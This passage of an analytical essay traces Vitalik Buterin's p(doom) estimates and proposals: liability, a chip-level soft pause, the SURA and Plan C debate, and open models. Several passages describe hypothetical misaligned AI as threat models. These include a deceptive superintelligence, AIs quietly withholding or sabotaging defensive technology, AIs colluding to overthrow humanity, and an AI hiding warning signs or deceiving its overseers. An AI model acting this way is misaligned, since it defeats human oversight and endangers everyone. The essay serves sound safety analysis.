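The day after the essay appeared, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it passage by passage. He agreed, as a gut feeling, that real events would be messier than the scenario, which he and his colleagues had kept simple partly to save words. He also agreed that slower progress would leave more room for defensive technology. But he thought that once a company and its government trusted a deceptive superintelligence, the AI would be both more capable than its opponents and in a stronger position.

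The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected to Buterin's method of considering possible attacks one by one. He argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better way to kill people than any that humans could list, so showing that three particular methods might fail offers little reassurance. Another commenter, Viliam, described how an AI could get around Buterin's defences. It could design a virus together with air filters that stopped every other virus, make disaster preparation unfashionable, and keep a list of anyone who prepared anyway.

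Nobody can refute the claim that an unknown method exists, but the claim gives no indication of how likely the method is to work. Buterin's best protection against surprises is that some of his defences are general. Good ventilation, for example, reduces the spread of any airborne virus, including ones nobody has thought of. But it doesn't help against attacks that don't go through the air, and every such gap gives the AI another option.

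Demski's other objection is more damaging because it applies to all the defences at once. In the scenario, the best AIs design the defensive technology and are all on the same side, so they could just not invent whatever would stop them, or make a poor version of it. Kokotajlo made the same point about the loyal personal AI. In this ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and DeepCent's AI is no more trustworthy than OpenBrain's. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo, thought it mattered more whether humans could learn to check an AI's aims. He expected a superintelligence to be able to prevent that, but thought an AI only somewhat smarter than people might struggle to.

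Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover, thought humans might catch an AI that held back good defensive ideas. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. An excellent idea from the experts that the AI had missed would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the suspicion would lead to action. He thought the AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects while leaving out the ones that mattered, and employees would disagree about whether this was sinister. He later conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and supported d/acc.

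They also disagreed about how close behind a friendly rival would have to be. Kokotajlo accepted that a company with an aligned superintelligence could install countermeasures in time, but thought it would probably lose if it were six months behind. Davidson replied that a takeover and building physical defences would each take years, so six months shouldn't matter much. The answer depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead makes an AI 1.8 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every seven months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. At the faster rate, even a three-month lead makes it 8 times as capable.

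Having many AIs wouldn't be enough if none of them were aligned. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what was left. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with humans and expose the rest in return for a reward, which humans could guarantee through the courts. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans couldn't enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. Finnveden liked the idea of offering deals, but he thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that humans would make a generous offer, even if one would prevent a takeover.

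The replies weaken Buterin's case most in the world AI 2027 describes, where one group of misaligned AIs is far ahead of everyone else. His case is stronger if several developers stay close together and at least one has an AI it can trust. Buterin also thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead. Kokotajlo invited him to write his own version of the scenario, running to 2035, and predicted he would struggle to explain who built the defensive tools before the leading AI could interfere.

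The dispute can change p(doom) a lot. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that someone builds a misaligned superintelligence. If it would certainly kill everyone, p(doom) is at least 40 percent, but if humans have a 70 percent chance of surviving it, this scenario contributes only 12 percent.

### Up to 12 percent

Buterin gave 12 percent as his actual estimate on 12 August 2025, a month after the essay. He was a guest on Doom Debates, where the investor Liron Shapira argues that AI is likely to destroy humanity, and he gave the number about nine minutes into the episode. The episode's title was a question about whether d/acc would protect humanity from superintelligent AI, which Buterin and Kokotajlo had disagreed about.

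It isn't clear why the number rose. Buterin spent most of the July essay arguing that extinction is less certain than people think, which wouldn't explain a higher estimate, but he also expressed some worries that could have raised it. He regarded military-adjacent actors as the main source of risk and feared that they would get themselves exempted from any treaty limiting AI. He was also concerned that many people saw victory for one well-meaning AI project as the only way forward.

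The meaning of the number may also have changed. The 12 percent has no well-known definition or time limit, and the original 10 percent seems to have been mainly about extinction. If Buterin thought in both years that extinction had an 8.5 percent chance and some other permanent disaster had a 3.5 percent chance, he could have answered 8.5 to a question about extinction and 12 to a question about doom in general without changing his mind.

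Even if the definition stayed the same, the changes are small. The following arithmetic is not Buterin's. It uses 8.5 percent as the midpoint of his 2024 answer and turns each estimate into odds, the chance of catastrophe compared with the chance of avoiding it. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence, if catastrophe is coming})}{P(\text{evidence, if it is not})}$$

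| Year | Estimate | Odds | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10% | 1 to 9 | |
| 2024 | 8.5% | 1 to 10.8 | multiplied by 0.84 |
| 2025 | 12% | 1 to 7.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |

Weak evidence would be enough to move an estimate from either 8 or 9 percent to 12 percent. Suppose rapid progress in AI had a 60 percent chance of happening if the world was heading for catastrophe, and a 40 percent chance if it wasn't. Seeing that progress would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, enough to explain the whole rise from 2024 to 2025. By comparison, someone at 12 percent would need evidence that multiplied the odds by 22 to reach 75 percent, the middle of Kokotajlo's range. Buterin's 2024 answer was also a spoken guess that began with "maybe", so some of the rise could just be imprecision.

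Buterin doesn't appear to have given a new figure in 2026. He discussed the risks in a debate with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, who promotes e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The summaries in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) and a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* mention concentrated power and loss of control, but no probability.

Buterin and Shapira disagreed again in September 2026, this time about Bitcoin. Shapira predicted that AI could make Bitcoin's price crash by 50 percent within two years by undermining its security, according to the OECD's *Debate Over AI-Driven Threats to Bitcoin's Security and Value* (2026). Buterin replied that cryptocurrency networks could adapt to new threats, much as he had argued about defences in general. Shapira's forecast has a deadline, but a crash alone wouldn't prove him right, because Bitcoin has lost half its value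 before for reasons unrelated to AI.

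## What to do about a one-in-ten risk: his proposals from 2025 to November 2026

When Buterin lowered his estimate to 8 or 9 percent in 2024, Wiblin said his own was about the same or slightly higher, and called it "almost a maximally inconvenient probability" for deciding what to do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that if the risk were one in 1,000, the benefits of AI would far outweigh it and developers should speed up. If it were one in two, carrying on as now would be crazy. He couldn't tell what developers should do if the risk was between 1 and 10 percent.

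Buterin felt the same pressure and compared it to COVID, which he thought was such a bad political problem because it was only a "medium-bad" medical one. Nobody would have cared about a disease no worse than flu, and everyone would have agreed to shut down within weeks over one that killed 45 percent of the people it infected. COVID fell in between, so people argued about which of the two it resembled. The argument about AI could last much longer, because nobody can measure p(doom) the way doctors could measure COVID's deadliness within a few months.

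A rough sum shows what the argument is about. Make the generous assumption that AI will end all death when it arrives, so that a year's delay costs about 60 million lives, and count only the 8 billion people alive now. If p is the chance that AI kills everyone, the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least this share of the risk:

$$\frac{60\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion} \times p}$$

Someone who shares Buterin's one-in-ten estimate should accept a year's delay if it would prevent at least 7.5 percent of the possible catastrophes, or about one in thirteen. At a risk of one in two, the threshold falls to 1.5 percent. At one in 1,000, the delay would have to remove 7.5 times the total risk, so even eliminating the risk wouldn't justify it. It is hard to know whether a delay would prevent any catastrophes or just let less careful developers catch up.

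### Liability and a pause button

Buterin gave his first detailed answer in January 2025, in his essay *d/acc: one year later*. He accepted that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, speeding up protective technology wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology.

His milder proposal was legal liability, which makes someone pay when AI does harm. Coinlive lists the three groups he had in mind: users, the deployers who offer AI as a service, and the developers who build it. Buterin thought it made most sense to start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Users who might have to pay for damage would choose an AI that follows instructions over one with goals of its own. Since many users couldn't afford the damages from a disaster, he was willing to make deployers and developers liable too. He also suggested making the owners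 of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses in a catastrophe liable, which would give laboratories and power companies a strong reason to improve their security.

Liability works worst for the largest harms. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue, and even in a smaller disaster a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion.

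Buterin would choose a global "soft pause" button if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", as Bitcoinist quotes him. If AI began to look dangerous, the button would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two to give people time to prepare. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only with new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. If any of them refused to sign, the chips would stop. Home computers would be exempt, which is partly why the cut would fall short of 100 percent.

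The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the three bodies couldn't stop one country's machines and leave another's running, or quietly exempt an army. Buterin has long worried that military users would escape any treaty on AI, and he thought a technical lock would resist exemptions better than a law. He also thought the button would be little burden to developers until someone used it.

A cut of that size would slow the training of new models. A training run that now takes 100 days would take almost three years with a tenth of the computing power, and about 27 years with a hundredth. But models need much less computing power to run than to train, so a dangerous AI that already existed might still be able to run on what was left. Researchers could also keep looking for more efficient methods during the pause, which developers could use as soon as it ended.

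The button would take time to install because chips already in use don't have the component, so anyone who expects superintelligence within three years would have to start installing it now. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips triples every year and every new chip can be paused. After two years, a ninth of the stock would still be old chips, so the largest possible cut would be 89 percent. After three years, it would be 96 percent.

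Requiring three signatures also makes an accidental pause more likely. If each body had a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in any week, because of a mistake or a political quarrel, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year would be

$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 52} \approx 0.79$$

If the chance of failure were 0.1 percent, this would fall to about 14 percent. Letting any two of the three bodies approve would make accidents much rarer, but two could then overrule one that had spotted a real danger.

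### Slowing down now or later

In March 2026 Buterin used the same idea to answer Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to halt construction of AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that he thought it would be better to have the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent, and worried that limits aimed at large data centres could hurt smaller, decentralised ones. A halt on construction would leave every existing chip running, so in an emergency it would do far less than such a cut. But a legislature could impose a halt without waiting for new chips or an international agreement.

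In April a16z posted his debate with Verdon about whether people can or should steer AI's progress. The aims of Verdon's movement, e/acc, conflict directly with a button that could cut off nearly all of AI's computing power. They also discussed who benefits if powerful AI is open source and decentralised, a question that became more important to Buterin later in the year.

In a July post on X, he described two camps with different expectations of AI, said he was open to a pause, and suggested agreeing on warning signs in advance. Such an agreement would suit people who disagree about p(doom). Someone who thinks the danger is remote gives up little by promising to pause if, say, a model is caught copying itself to outside computers, because they don't expect that to happen. But the signs have to be visible while people can still act on them, and an AI capable of taking over might hide them.

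### Quit or race

By November the argument was about what people inside AI companies should do. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write AI 2027, had published *Against SURA*, a post about "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies worried about AI's aims must stop building it even if their rivals carry on, worried employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others don't.

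Alexander would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks this probably won't happen, so in many of the futures where humanity survives, there is no global pause and people have to manage with what he calls Plan C. It matters a great deal who is ahead in these futures, because if every careful company has stopped and every careful researcher has quit, careless people will build superintelligence.

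Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a global pause, and that AI kills everyone in 3 percent of futures with a pause and 12 percent of futures where careful companies lead a race. The total risk is

$$0.1 \times 0.03 + 0.9 \times 0.12 = 0.111$$

If SURA makes the careful companies stop, and the risk is 20 percent when careless ones lead, SURA lowers the total risk only if it raises the chance of a global pause from 10 percent to more than 52 percent. If the risk when careless companies lead is only 14 percent, a rise to about 26 percent is enough. People who expect all the leading companies to fail in much the same way should therefore find SURA far more attractive than people who think one of them is much safer.

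In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) supports Alexander. He argues that safety takes money and time that only a company with a lead can spare, and that if the leaders paused, riskier companies could catch up. His post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company, though he says his views are independent of his sponsor.

Mowshowitz calls the point about futures without a pause Alexander's strongest, but expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even then. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In his version, one company would stop training more capable models, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody else followed. In the calculation above, the risk without a global pause would then stay close to 12 percent, so even a small increase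 in the chance of a pause could be worth the lost time. The company would still have to decide whether its rivals were following, and Irving himself says companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

### Why Buterin rejects Plan C

Buterin joined the argument on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He claimed only medium confidence and said Alexander had been one of his heroes since he was a teenager. He wrote that some people expect AI to be as important as the industrial revolution without replacing everything humans do, while others think superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. He could understand why someone who heard that the second group was still building it at full speed might ask whether they were "some kind of death cult".

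In his four-step summary of Plan C, safety-minded companies first race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves. They then work on making one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Alexander uses the name more broadly, according to Mowshowitz, to cover everything other than a global pause.

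Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and the openly nationalist idea that America should win the race and set the terms. Plan C is more thoughtful and better intentioned, but in both cases a group decides it is the good side and speeds up to reach dangerous AI first.

His moral objection comes from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. One of them distinguished symmetric weapons such as violence, which works as well for bad people as for good ones, from asymmetric weapons such as honest debate, which favours whoever has the better evidence. Buterin takes from these essays the rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Seeking a lead in AI breaks this rule, because a lead gives power to whoever has it and every competitor can believe that it deserves to win.

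In practice, Plan C may fail once several groups follow it. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that companies calling themselves safety-focused could come to see faster progress or weaker safeguards at similar companies as threats. The pressure to stay ahead would then encourage them to keep secrets and trust fewer and fewer others.

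Distrust between companies could use up most of the time that Plan C is meant to provide. For example, two careful companies might be due to reach the danger point in January and March, and a careless one in December. If the careful companies trust each other, they have eleven months from January for safety work. But if the leader thinks only its own AI will be safe, it has just the two months before the second company reaches that point.

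EconoTimes describes a more aggressive Plan C than Buterin does in his own summary. In its account, the leading laboratories push for a worldwide halt and share out the gains later, whereas Buterin describes a voluntary pause among safety-minded companies. His objection is strongest against the aggressive version, because a company that tries to halt everyone else gives its rivals an obvious reason to resist. The voluntary version already includes cooperation, so the question is whether that cooperation would hold under pressure.

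In a reply that appears in part in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree, but he denies that the better side should then surrender. He hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he wants a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons but wouldn't want one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

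The comparison with Ukraine leaves out the main danger, since Ukraine's army isn't building something that might kill everyone, including the people it protects. Pace offers other comparisons he thinks fit better. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government. A citizens' militia decides to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too.

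In the Mexican example, the careful side is dangerous too, but the example depends on a government strong enough to stop both groups. If there were such an authority for AI, it could impose a pause on everyone, which Alexander also wants. Pace's last example avoids this problem because it is about what an employee should do when a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its people are "more upstanding" than the competition.

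Buterin's argument shows that Plan C would be a bad rule for everyone to follow, but not that a careful company makes the world safer by stopping alone when the others won't. To establish that, he would need to show that stopping makes a wider agreement more likely, or that the careful company isn't much safer than its rivals.

### Open models and a one-in-ten risk

Buterin also sympathises with laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He finds it hard to take seriously the label "distillation attackers", which critics use for developers who train their models on the answers of a competitor's model. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that open models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools.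 He also doubts that national plans to share AI's wealth would give anyone abroad an enforceable claim to it.

This is hard to reconcile with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Someone who wants to use it for an attack can remove its safeguards and run it where no company is watching. Releasing models openly would also weaken both of his proposals from 2025, since developers can't supervise a model that runs on other people's machines, and the soft pause doesn't cover home computers. The soft pause could still prevent the training of stronger open models, which requires industrial chips.

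Whether open models raise or lower p(doom) depends on where the danger comes from. Buterin hasn't published a breakdown of his 10 percent, but suppose it consists of 7 points from a leading laboratory's AI taking over and 3 points from people misusing AI to cause a catastrophe. If open models cut the takeover risk by a third but double the misuse risk, the total rises to 10.7 percent. If the split is 9 and 1, the same changes reduce the total to 8 percent. Buterin's fear of concentrated power is another reason to favour open models, but his 10 percent might not include the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

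The position is easiest to defend while open models are well behind closed ones, because companies can use the strongest AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. On 3 December, after American agencies and eight technology companies had called for a rapid switch to new encryption, Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Defenders would have open models too, but they would need much longer to replace the world's encryption than attackers would need to download a model.

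Open models can also shorten a safety pause. Under Plan C, careful companies can wait only until the others catch up, and a strong open model gives every competitor a better starting point. Buterin could reply that the pause should therefore include the open laboratories, and that they are more likely to join if it binds everyone equally than if it is designed to keep them behind.

He ends the essay by asking how he would approach AI safety if he expected superintelligence sooner and were more worried about open models. EconoTimes reports one proposal that would suit that case, a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's parameters between jurisdictions so that no single organisation holds the whole model. As with the soft pause, control would depend on several parties agreeing. This would make it harder for one government or company to steal the model or use it in secret. It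 would protect less against a model that deceived all the parties, since they might unanimously approve something harmful.

EconoTimes reports that Buterin offers SURA as one option for employees who think the work is too dangerous. They could also move to work devoted entirely to social benefit, or leave the field without a public fight.
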